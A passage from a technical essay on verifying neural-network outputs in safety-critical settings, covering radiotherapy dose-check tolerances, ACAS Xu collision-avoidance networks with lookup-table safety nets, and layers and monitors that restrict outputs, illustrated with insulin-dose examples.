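A clinic cannot count the errors its check misses, but it knows how many flags its staff can investigate. Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, observe that the number of false alarms usually determines the tolerance in practice. They therefore fixed the share of plans that would fail and asked how strict a tolerance each checking method could support.

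The 100 patients had 20 kinds of treatment, for conditions ranging from brain tumours to sarcomas of the leg. All the plans came from Eclipse, a conventional program, with a conventional dose calculation called Acuros XB. The researchers inserted no errors. They recalculated the dose for each plan with Mobius3D, which uses a faster, approximate method, and with SciMoCa, which simulates individual particles of radiation (the Monte Carlo method). They ran SciMoCa twice, once with the vendor's generic description of the treatment beam and once with a description fitted to the hospital's own machines.

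With fewer than 10% of plans failing, the methods supported these limits:

| Second calculation | Gamma tolerances | Share of points that must pass | Largest difference in mean target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobius3D | 3%, 3 mm | 90% | 4.5% |
| SciMoCa, generic beam | 2%, 2 mm | 95% | 1.5% |
| SciMoCa, fitted beam | 2%, 1 mm | 95% | 1% |

A plan with 3% too much dose in the target could therefore pass the dose limit for Mobius3D but fail the one for SciMoCa, even though reviewers would have a similar number of flags to check with each program. When the researchers applied the 1.5% limit and the matching gamma limit to both programs, 56% of plans failed both tests with Mobius3D, compared with 2% for SciMoCa with the fitted beam. Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably assume that stricter limits make a check more sensitive, but the number of extra errors caught could not be measured from the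 study because it had no independent record of which plans were faulty.

The number of plans flagged also depends on how two tests are combined. With Mobius3D at its own limits, 11% of plans failed on the gamma index and 10% on the target dose; 3% failed on both and 18% on at least one. Flagging only plans that fail both tests avoids most of the review work but misses any fault that shows up in only one test.

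Some of the disagreements came from how Eclipse and SciMoCa treated the edge of the body and the foam that holds a patient still, not from the plans. In five lung plans, the generic beam description gave a lower target dose than Eclipse, but the fitted description did not, so the reference was at fault. Such disagreements are worth tracing because removing their cause allows a tighter tolerance. Averaging two calculations can also help. *Clinical implementation of a secondary dose calculation system for patient-specific quality assurance* (2025) recalculated 140 conventional plans with two algorithms and found that their average was closer to the planned doses than either alone.

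### Plans made by networks

Recent studies of network-made plans report more on the quality of the plans than on the checks. *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (2026) used Acuros XB to calculate doses for its network's plans and tested whether the plans were no worse than conventional ones. In *Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2026), 11 of 15 network-made plans were acceptable without edits, three needed minor edits and one was unacceptable. The unacceptable plan had excessive hot spots and a rather high dose to the lens of the eye.

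A second dose calculation would probably have agreed with that plan, because it only tests whether the patient will receive the stated dose. To check whether that dose is a good one, a clinic needs a different reference, such as limits for each organ or a plan made by a person.

*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 months of treatment planning at a hospital in Groningen. A network predicted the best dose pattern for each of 78 patients with throat cancer, and conventional software turned the prediction into a plan that the treatment machine could deliver. A planner then adjusted the plan, using a simple statistical formula that estimated how low the dose to each healthy organ could go. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a complete plan by hand for comparison. Finally,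 a doctor, a planner and a physicist reviewed the plan slice by slice.

The team accepted all 78 adjusted plans, though ten fell slightly short of a target for tumour coverage. The study does not report how many errors were caught or missed, and the perfect acceptance rate may mean either that the plans were good or that the checks were weak. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that 2.3% of plans failed, and warns that a clinic where no plan ever fails may have checks that are not sensitive enough.

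In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) counted the errors caught. Their system outlines the organs and plans the treatment automatically, but a person still enters the prescribed dose and the margin, the extra width around the tumour that allows for movement and uncertainty. The researchers made plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. The wrong dose was 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and the wrong margin was 3 mm on every side instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

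The plans with wrong margins met their dose goals for the target as entered. Measured against the correct target, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate region fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. A second calculation that used the entered target would not reveal the shortfall.

Five physicists then reviewed the plans without seeing the entry form. By the paper's count, they caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms. Two physicists made no comment on the margins of any plan, so they missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four but also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Some measured the margins by hand, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. Others recreated them in different software, which draws a margin slightly differently. In effect, they had a reference but no suitable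 tolerance. Court and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to expect agreement to within a millimetre, and they propose default margins and a warning when someone changes them.

Networks can also do the checking. *A feasibility study of deep learning prediction model for VMAT patient-specific QA* (2025) trained a network on 710 plans from conventional software to predict the percentage of points that would pass in a phantom measurement. The network separated passing from failing plans well, with an AUC of about 0.9. Its average error was 1.1 percentage points for tolerances of 3% and 3 mm, but the measured percentages varied so little that always guessing their average would have been wrong by only about 1.5 points. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) argues that a small average error in such models is little help with clinical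 decisions, and that low sensitivity to failing plans puts patients at risk. Even a perfect prediction of the phantom result would miss the errors that the phantom measurement misses.

In *MedPhysBench* (2026), language models checked written dose calculations that contained planted errors. The five best models detected nearly every error with few false alarms, but most of the errors were large, and none involved wrong input data. When twelve models did the calculations themselves, four were almost always right. The few mistakes those four made included doses wrong by a factor of ten and a missing correction for distance from the radiation source. At a clinic using conventional software, staff once applied a distance correction by hand that the software had already made, so every patient treated with the affected technique received too little radiation. *MedPhysBench* concludes that its results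 do not justify using a language model as the only check on a clinical calculation.

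## What can be done when the right answer is known for every input?

A second dose calculation is only approximate, so hospitals have to set a tolerance and review disagreements. For a few tasks, engineers have worked out the right answer in advance for every point on a grid of possible inputs, so they can test a network at every grid point. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

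ACAS Xu uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A cap like the one on insulin doses would not help, because any of the five can be right in one encounter and disastrous in another. The goal is to prevent near mid-air collisions, which Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues define in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

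Engineers calculated the advisories on the ground. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next situations with given probabilities and costs. They used this model to calculate an expected cost for each advisory in each situation and saved the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the current situation and selects the advisory with the lowest cost.

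### From gigabytes to megabytes

The original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of costs, according to *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016). Removing grid points where the costs change smoothly reduced this by a factor of 180, to just over 2 GB. That is still more than the 512 MB of memory that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives for a recent flight management computer.

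Julian and colleagues trained a network of about 600,000 weights to reproduce the smaller table. The network takes up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

Other papers give different sizes. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, give 4 GB for the tables, while Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, list five tables of 944 MB each, or 4.7 GB in total. Much of the difference is probably because the papers describe different tables. The table that Julian and colleagues used has 120 million states with five four-byte costs each, or 2.4 GB. The five later tables have about 449 million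 states in total and would need about 4.5 GB with two-byte costs.

The figures for the 45 networks are harder to reconcile. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB, but ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from a research institute in Toulouse, gives 3 MB. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so at four bytes per number all 45 need about 2.4 MB.

The first network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states. Most states need no manoeuvre and are easy to learn, so this average obscures more frequent errors in the states that do need one. With an ordinary training method, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory had the lowest cost.

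Boniol and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested five of the 45 later networks. The five matched the tables in 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" states but in only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from testing the networks against a newer table than the one they were trained on. Even so, average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the states where an aircraft is in danger.

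### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues proposed using the network only where they could show that it agrees with the table. Their hybrid design keeps an extract of the table, called a safety net, for all other situations.

The first step takes place on the ground. The researchers divide the space of possible inputs into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid lines. One box might cover distances from 4,000 to 5,000 feet, together with a narrow range of directions and headings. A network passes on a box if

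advisories the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives in the box

Testing sample points cannot establish this, because a box contains infinitely many positions between the grid points. The researchers used software that calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole box at once. For example, if *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − *y* must lie between 1 and 4. A program can carry such limits through every layer to bound the cost the network assigns to each advisory. Suppose the cost of a strong left turn lies between 10 and 14 throughout a box and every other cost is at least 15. The strong left turn then has the lowest cost everywhere in that box, so it must be the network's advisory there.

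If another advisory's cost might be as low as 13, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated limits can be wider than the true range. The researchers ran a fast tool of this kind, DeepPoly, on every box, then ran two slower programs, Reluplex and Planet, on the inconclusive ones. These try to find a position in the box where the network gives an advisory that the table does not, or prove that none exists. The fast pass took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the slow one took 48 to 63 hours.

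Every box that fails goes into the safety net. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls inside one of these boxes. If it does, the system takes the advisory from the stored extract of the table, and otherwise it runs the network. The system doesn't need to compare the network's output with a reference in flight, because the earlier comparison covered the whole of each box. A false alarm, where a box is in the safety net although the network would have been right there, only uses some extra memory, because the aircraft still gets the table's advisory.

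The guarantee is weaker at the boundaries between advisories. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, and the network must match it. In the other 13%, the network may give any advisory the table gives at one of the box's corners. If one corner calls for a strong left turn and another for a strong right, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, even close to the corner that calls for the other.

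### How large is the extract?

Damour and colleagues first tested the design on a reduced problem, with both aircraft at constant speed and no vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes defined by distance, direction and heading. They report a safety net of 4.1 kB for one of their two preferred network designs and 4.0 kB for the other. Christensen and colleagues, citing the same paper, give 162 kB and 39 kB. At 24 bytes per box, 4.1 kB would hold about 170 of the 304,000 boxes, and 162 kB would hold about 6,750, or 2.2%.

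Later results are less favourable. According to ANITI, the proof succeeded on 84–94% of the same 304,000 boxes, depending on how the network was trained, which leaves between 18,000 and 49,000 for the safety net. When the two speeds could vary, the number of boxes rose to about 36.8 million. For two of the networks, the proof succeeded on about 93% of these boxes, after 29 days for one network and three days for the other. At least 2.4 million boxes remained. Each needs ten four-byte numbers to mark its edges, so the list alone would take about 97 MB, many times the size of the networks.

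### Testing every grid point

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, developed a simpler version. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety net as a sparse table that holds only the points where the networks are known to fail. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested it on two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran each network on every grid point and saved the full table's advisory wherever the network was wrong.

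| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points tested | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the saved exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Exceptions make up almost all of the second system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink it to about 20 MiB (about 21 MB).

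The networks were trained and tested on the same points. This would normally make a test worthless, but it is valid here because the networks will never receive an input that was not in the test. A poor network lengthens the list of exceptions without making the system less accurate.

The system rounds every real situation to the nearest grid point so that the network receives only tested inputs. In the turning system, directions are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 40,000 feet away can be more than 3,000 feet to one side of the position the system uses. The guarantee covers the grid points but does not show that their advisories are right for the positions around them. ACAS Xu rounds in the same way when it uses the original table. Damour and colleagues' design needs no rounding because its check covers whole boxes.

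### Agreement with the table and safety in the air

Complete agreement with the table removes every error the network adds but keeps every error in the table. In the formula from Melliar-Smith's report, the safety net reduces *g* × *f* to zero and leaves *F*, the rate of shared errors, unchanged. The table depends on assumptions about how aircraft move and on the penalties its designers assigned to collisions and unnecessary alerts. If real intruders turn more sharply than these assumptions allow, the table and the network will both give the wrong advisory.

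Simulations show that the table is imperfect. Julian and colleagues simulated more than 1.5 million encounters, concentrating on near misses and weighting each encounter by its likelihood. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, about 18% lower, although the network was trained only on the table. The researchers attribute the improvement to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points, which sometimes produced an earlier alert. In one encounter, an aircraft following the table turned left too late, reversed direction to pass behind the intruder and came too close. The network advised the left turn sooner, and the aircraft passed safely in front.

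The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of danger. The same study also compressed the table without a network, by merging similar parts. The most compressed version gave a different advisory from the original in 11.6% of states, yet its collision probability was almost unchanged at 1.55 in 10,000, though it raised more alerts. A safety net that enforces agreement with the table could remove some of a network's improvements along with its mistakes. This is especially likely in the DLR version, because its network never receives positions between grid points.

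Boniol and colleagues tested the newer tables against ten rules that earlier researchers had written for the networks. Four rules, including some that researchers had previously proved for a few of the networks, failed in at least one of the five tables. It is unclear whether the tables or the rules are wrong, since the tables are the official reference and the rules only describe how people expect a sensible system to behave.

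Agreement with the table still has practical value. Damour and colleagues point out that aviation authorities have already recognised the tables as part of a standard, so a system that reproduces them can rely on that work. Simulations of whole encounters using the table will also apply to a system that gives the table's advisory every time, because the aircraft will follow the same path. These simulations matter because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the next inputs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that checking a network at single moments therefore does not establish that an encounter will end safely.

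### Why complete references are rare

A table like this needs a small number of inputs and a way to calculate the right output for each combination. The racing car's smaller network takes nine laser readings. If each reading could have 100 values, there would be 10^18 combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years. A camera image has far more possible combinations. Even the DLR turning system keeps its tables small by fixing both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

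Insulin dosing has few inputs, but nobody can calculate the best dose for each combination. A table filled with doses from the short formula would contain the formula's mistakes, including the overdose after exercise.

When a complete and trusted table exists, the main reason to use a network is to save memory or time. A network may not save time. The first ACAS Xu network was about 100 times slower than a table lookup. But Boniol and colleagues tested the later, much smaller networks on a desktop computer and measured an average of 1.6 microseconds for a network and 123 microseconds for the table. ACAS Xu needs only one decision per second, so either is fast enough.

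Other methods can save memory without introducing errors. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs in which identical branches share the same storage. The diagram reproduces the table's advisory at every grid point and takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. A set of networks needs only 0.5 MB per table, but adding a safety net brings this to at least 65 MB, according to an earlier estimate that the paper cites. The diagram was also faster than the networks, averaging 0.45 microseconds.

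A disadvantage of the diagrams is that they contain only the best advisory for each state, while ACAS Xu needs the costs of all five advisories to choose a manoeuvre when several intruders are nearby. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the costs would make the diagrams much larger. A network trained to reproduce the costs can approximate them, but the DLR networks can't provide them because they were also trained on only the best advisory.

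## How can a network be kept from giving certain outputs?

An ACAS Xu network can give only five advisories, however badly it performs, because its designers set that limit when they chose the task. Designers can also restrict outputs later by building a final layer that produces only permitted values, adding a step that corrects other values, or having a monitor reject them. To compare these methods, suppose that an insulin network is allowed to give any dose from 0 to 4 units.

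### Choosing from a fixed list

A network that chooses from a list calculates a score for each item, and the system takes the item with the highest score. The system can't output anything outside the list, whatever the network's weights. A dosing network could choose among nine doses, from 0 to 4 units in steps of half a unit. The system can also shorten the list for a particular input. If glucose is below 80 mg/dL, it can ignore the scores of all doses except zero. Developers can restrict a language model to a few set answers in much the same way.

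Restricting the output to a list makes it coarser. With steps of half a unit, the nearest available dose can be a quarter of a unit off, enough to change glucose by 10 mg/dL in the patient described earlier. More seriously, the right answer may not be on the list. If a tractor passes a speed camera whose network can output only car, truck, bus or motorcycle, the network has to pick one of the four, and the winning score may look ordinary. Adding "other" to the list helps, but only if the training data contained enough examples that fit none of the four classes.

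### Building the limits into the final layer

When the output is a number, developers often just add a penalty during training for each output that breaks a limit. This makes violations rarer but guarantees nothing for new inputs. A final layer can give a guarantee. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Dynamics Models to Natural Constraints*, use the formula

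output = lower limit + σ(*z*) × (upper limit − lower limit), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *z* is the number that the rest of the network calculates. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the output always lies between the limits.

ConstraintNet extends this idea to several outputs at once. Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues presented it in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* in 2021. In its main form, the permitted region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a triangle or a box. The network calculates one score *z* for each of the region's *M* corners and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

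*w*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ ÷ (e^*z*₁ + … + e^*z*_M)

The output is the weighted average of the corners *v*:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_M *v*_M

The exponentials are all positive, so no weight can be negative, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to one. An average of the corners with such weights cannot lie outside the region they enclose. The guarantee therefore holds for every input and every setting of the network's parameters, even before training.

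A range of doses from 0 to 4 units has two corners, 0 and 4. If the network gives them scores of 0 and 1.1, the exponentials are 1 and about 3, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The dose is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3 units. No weight can be exactly 1, so the dose can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it. The network could therefore give a dose of exactly zero only if its output were rounded.

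The system can supply different corners for each input. The same two weights would give 1.5 units if the range were 0 to 2, so Brosowsky and colleagues also feed the network a description of the current region. In training, they pair each example with randomly chosen regions that contain the right answer, and the network learns to give the same answer for each of them. They also describe layers for other shapes. For instance, a region with dents can be divided into triangles, with an additional output to choose between them.

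In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) train networks to follow rules that link inputs to outputs, such as a rule that a vehicle must stop if an object comes in front of it. During training, a program called a constraint solver helps set the last layer's weights so that the rule holds for every input within stated bounds, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside them. Goyal and colleagues suggest taking the bounds from the smallest and largest values in the training data.

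Limits on single outputs may also fail to enforce a rule about how outputs compare, because two predictions can each stay within their limits and still be in the wrong order. Sridhar and colleagues wanted a network that predicts glucose to respect the rule that more insulin means lower glucose. They divided the input space into up to 2,000 regions and calculated limits for each from a simple formula that obeys the rule. The average violation was 1.315 with ordinary training, 1.245 with a penalty and 0.0026 with the limits, but the largest violation with the limits was still 0.1775.

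### Clamping and the nearest permitted point

A correction step leaves the network as it is and changes its output afterwards. The simplest correction is clamping, the method behind the cap on insulin doses:

corrected dose = min(max(raw dose, lower limit), upper limit)

A raw dose of 3 units stays at 3, and a raw dose of 7.3 becomes 4. (The 3 units from the weighted average are not a corrected version of 7.3. That network has a different final layer and never calculates a raw dose.)

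Clamping cannot increase the worst error if the limits include every right answer, according to a lemma in *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025). If the patient needs 3.5 units, clamping an output of 7.3 to the upper limit of 4 reduces the error from 3.8 units to 0.5. But if the patient needs 6 units after a large meal, the right answer is above the limit, and clamping increases the error from 1.3 units to 2.

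Clamping each output separately does not work when a limit applies to several outputs together. Suppose a system sets a meal dose and a correction dose, each between 0 and 4 units, and the total must not exceed 6. The network gives 5 and 4. Clamping gives 4 and 4, a total of 8. A more general correction moves the raw output *r* to the nearest permitted point, by solving

minimise ½‖*y* − *r*‖² over all permitted outputs *y*

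where ‖*y* − *r*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two. In the example, the nearest permitted pair is 3.5 and 2.5, which takes 1.5 units off each dose. With a single output and a single range, the nearest point is just the clamped value.

Brosowsky and colleagues compared this correction with ConstraintNet on photographs of faces. The networks had to locate the nose and both eyes inside a box around the face. In a second version, the eyes also had to be above the nose and in the right order from left to right. In a third, the networks had to locate only the nose, inside a triangle. The errors below are mean squared errors summed over all coordinates, and the times are for the whole test set.

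| Permitted region | Error: no limits | Error: nearest point | Error: ConstraintNet | Time: nearest point | Time: ConstraintNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 17.4 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 64.8 s | 33.2 s |
| Box and relative positions | 17.4 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 67.5 s | 33.7 s |
| Triangle, nose only | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 295.5 s | 34.2 s |

A network without limits took 32.9 seconds, so ConstraintNet's guarantee added almost no time. Its improvement in accuracy over that network is less impressive, because the researchers generated the regions around the known answers, which gave the restricted networks each answer's approximate location. Comparing the two restricted networks is fairer, and ConstraintNet was only slightly more accurate than the other one.

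### Why it matters when the correction is added

In a second experiment, Brosowsky and colleagues trained networks in a simulator to follow the car ahead at a gap of two seconds. The output is an acceleration, and its permitted range changes from moment to moment. The upper limit leaves enough room to brake, given a prediction of what the car ahead will do. The lower limit prevents reversing and keeps braking within an international standard. After a million training steps, the results were:

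| | Crash rate | Error in the gap | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Clamped | 0.0% | 4.8 | 1.52 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.0% | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Both restricted networks avoided crashes in this test, but the clamped one drove much worse than the unrestricted network. The paper does not report the spread of the clamped results, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, describe a problem that may explain the poor driving. Training proceeds by small changes to the weights that improve the output. But clamping turns raw doses of 7.2, 7.3 and 40 units all into 4, so a small change to a raw dose of 7.3 doesn't affect the result, and training gets no signal. Moving an output made of several numbers to the nearest permitted point has the same drawback.

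Their alternative pulls every raw output towards an anchor, a chosen point inside the permitted region, by an amount that never makes two different outputs equal. For a single dose with the anchor at 2 units, one formula of this type is

output = 2 + *k* × (clamped dose − 2), where *k* = (1 + *d*²) ÷ (2 + *d*²)

and *d* is the distance from the raw dose to the anchor. A raw dose of 7.3 then becomes 3.93 and a raw dose of 40 becomes 3.999. In principle, one could work back from the output to the raw dose. In practice, a pump that rounds to a tenth of a unit would give 4.0 for raw doses of both 10 and 40.

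A correction added only after training can also spoil a network's behaviour, because the network never learned to work within the limits. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When they added the correction after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When they trained the network with the correction in place, the robot came close to the goal without a collision.

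### Enforcing many limits exactly

CAffNet satisfies any number of linear limits exactly, as long as at least one output satisfies them all. Zhao and colleagues write the limits as *A*(*x*)*y* ≤ *b*(*x*), where *y* is the output and *A* and *b* can depend on the input *x*. If the raw output satisfies every limit, it passes through unchanged. If not, CAffNet goes through combinations of limits and, for each combination, calculates a candidate output that meets those limits with equality. It discards candidates that break any other limit and uses the remaining one closest to the raw output.

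In the example with two doses, the raw output was 5 and 4. Reducing the meal dose exactly to its limit gives 4 and 4, which exceeds the limit on the total. Reducing the total exactly to its limit gives 3.5 and 2.5, which is within both limits. Meeting both limits exactly gives 4 and 2, which is also permitted but slightly further from the raw output. The layer therefore outputs 3.5 and 2.5.

The formula for a candidate is

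candidate = *f* − *A*†(*Af* − *b*) + (*I* − *A*†*A*)*w*

where *f* is the raw output, *A* and *b* now contain only the chosen limits, *A*† is the pseudoinverse of *A* (a substitute for division by a matrix) and *I* is the identity matrix. The middle term moves the raw output to the chosen limits by the shortest route. The last term slides it along them by an amount that depends on *w*, which a second network learns. In the example, it could change 3.5 and 2.5 to 3.8 and 2.2 if that led to better results, with the total still at 6.

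The number of combinations can become very large. The two doses have five limits (two lower, two upper and one on the total), which give 15 combinations. Ten outputs with 40 limits would give about 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues describe a version that tries fewer combinations, and list scalability as future work.

They tested the method on 1,000 optimisation problems with five outputs, where a lower score is better:

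| | Average score | Equations broken | Time for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser | −0.349 | none | 25.7 s |
| Network trained with a penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| CAffNet, standard network | −0.343 | none | 1.3 s |
| CAffNet, reduced version | −0.343 | none | 0.7 s |
| CAffNet, transformer | −0.158 | none | 1.3 s |

The standard version came close to the optimiser's score in about a twentieth of the time, but took roughly a thousand times as long as the network trained with a penalty. The version built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, satisfied every limit but had the worst score. CAffNet also broke no limits in the robot test. Its cost, which combined distance from the goal with control effort, was about twice that of the network trained with a penalty, but that network collided with obstacles.

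For larger problems, an approximate solution may be good enough. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) approaches the nearest permitted point by alternating between two simpler problems. The layer meets equations exactly, but because it stops after a set number of rounds, it may miss other limits by a small amount. A designer who cannot accept an excess of 0.001 units can set the limit at 3.999 instead of 4.

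On a problem with 1,000 outputs and 1,000 constraints, Πnet took 6 milliseconds and a conventional solver took about 10 seconds. On a batch of 1,024 such problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and the solver took almost three hours. The solver was faster on single problems of a smaller and easier type, taking 1.9 milliseconds compared with Πnet's 5.5.

Πnet needs the set of permitted outputs to be convex, and CAffNet needs linear limits. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by repeatedly replacing them with straight approximations near the current output. Under certain conditions, the final output comes as close to satisfying the limits as the designer requires.

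### Rejecting an output, or letting the model abstain

If a monitor rejects a raw dose of 7.3 units, the fallback sets the dose instead. This makes sense when an output far outside the permitted set suggests that something has gone wrong, since 4 units may then be no better justified than 7.3. The risk is that the fallback gives too little insulin, as in the earlier meal case.

A model can abstain when an output is permitted but doubtful, for example when its highest score is below a threshold. This threshold is hard to choose because a network's scores can be high even when it is often wrong. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using cases with known answers. It gives a *prediction set* instead of a single answer, which is a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

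Suppose the speed camera's network gives each type of vehicle a weight, and the weights add up to one. The developers take 99 vehicles not used in training. For each, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the weight on the right type, and they sort the scores from smallest to largest. If they want a 90% probability that a new vehicle's prediction set contains the right type, they take the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every type with a weight of at least 0.3. A vehicle with weights of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.05 for "bus" gets the set {truck}, and the system can act. A vehicle with weights of 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "bus" gets {truck, bus}, and the system passes the photograph to a person.

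In general, with *n* test cases and an accepted miss rate of *α*, the developers take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and the guarantee is

P(the prediction set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

This guarantee holds for any network, however opaque. The proof assumes only that the new case and the test cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new vehicle's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the traffic changes after the test, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

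The 90% is also an average over all cases. If the camera sees 1,000 vehicles, about 100 of the prediction sets may be wrong. If 800 of the sets contain a single type, all 100 errors could be among them, and 12.5% of the answers the system acts on would be wrong. Developers should therefore count the errors among accepted answers separately, both overall and for each group that matters, since this average can hide poor performance on one group, as a known-answer test can.

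### What the methods guarantee and what they hide

| Method | Guarantee | Accuracy | Extra time | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The answer is on the list | Limited by the choice of items | None | That no item fits |
| ConstraintNet | The output is inside the region | Slightly better than nearest point on faces | Almost none | How far an unrestricted network would have gone |
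| Clamping | Each output is within its own range | No worse if the right answer is permitted, but can hamper training | Almost none | The size of the excess |
| Nearest point | Joint limits hold, exactly or within a tolerance | Best when the network trains with it | From little to many times the network's own | The size and direction of the excess |
| Rejection | No forbidden output takes effect | Depends on the fallback | The check and the fallback | Little, if the system records each rejection |

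Clamping can hide a warning, such as a raw dose of 7.3 units or the 40-unit dose described earlier. If the network normally gives 1 to 3 units, a dose that high may mean that a sensor has failed or that the patient is in a state the training data did not cover. Clamping and rejection therefore work well together. The system could clamp raw doses of up to 4.5 units, reject anything higher and record every dose it clamps or rejects.

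ConstraintNet has no raw dose to record. A long run of doses near 4 units might mean that the network would give higher doses without the limit, or that the patient needs about 4 units. Developers could recover the warning by running an unrestricted network alongside ConstraintNet and using its output only to raise an alarm.

### Who decides what is permitted?

None of these methods can determine whether the permitted set is a good one. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantees cover only the specified limits and do not show that those limits are complete. In the car-following test, the limits came partly from a published standard and partly from the researchers' own calculation of a safe distance. For insulin, a manufacturer might set an absolute maximum and a doctor might set a lower one for each patient.

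A 2020 version of the ConstraintNet paper, by Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, says that the region could come from a human expert, a set of rules or a second neural network. With a second network, the guarantee is only as good as that network. If a face detector draws its box around half a face, ConstraintNet will still place both eyes inside the box, so one will be in the wrong place. The 2021 paper warns that badly chosen limits could lead to discrimination in decisions about people, such as the selection of applicants.

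A set of permitted outputs can exclude right answers if it is too tight and let harmful ones through if it is too loose. A fixed range can do both. With a limit of 4 units, a patient who needs 6 after a large meal will get too little every time, even if the network is perfect. In the patient described earlier, one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so a permitted dose of 4 units lowers it by 160. At a starting level of 240 mg/dL that leaves 80, but the same dose before bed, at a level of 120, could be fatal.

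Limits that change with the situation can fix both problems. For example, the system could permit only doses that keep predicted glucose above 70 mg/dL. With glucose at 240 and one unit still active, the upper limit would be (240 − 70) ÷ 40 − 1, or 3.25 units. At 120 with no insulin active, it would be 1.25 units. But the limit depends on the sensor. If the sensor reads 240 when the true level is 120, the limit rises along with the network's dose and no longer protects the patient.

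Developers can test a set of permitted outputs before they use it by counting how many known right answers from past cases it would exclude and how many known harmful outputs it would allow. If the right dose was above 4 units in 3% of past cases, a 4-unit limit would cause underdoses at about that rate. Raising the limit would avoid some of those underdoses but permit larger overdoses, and someone with medical responsibility has to decide which risk is worse.

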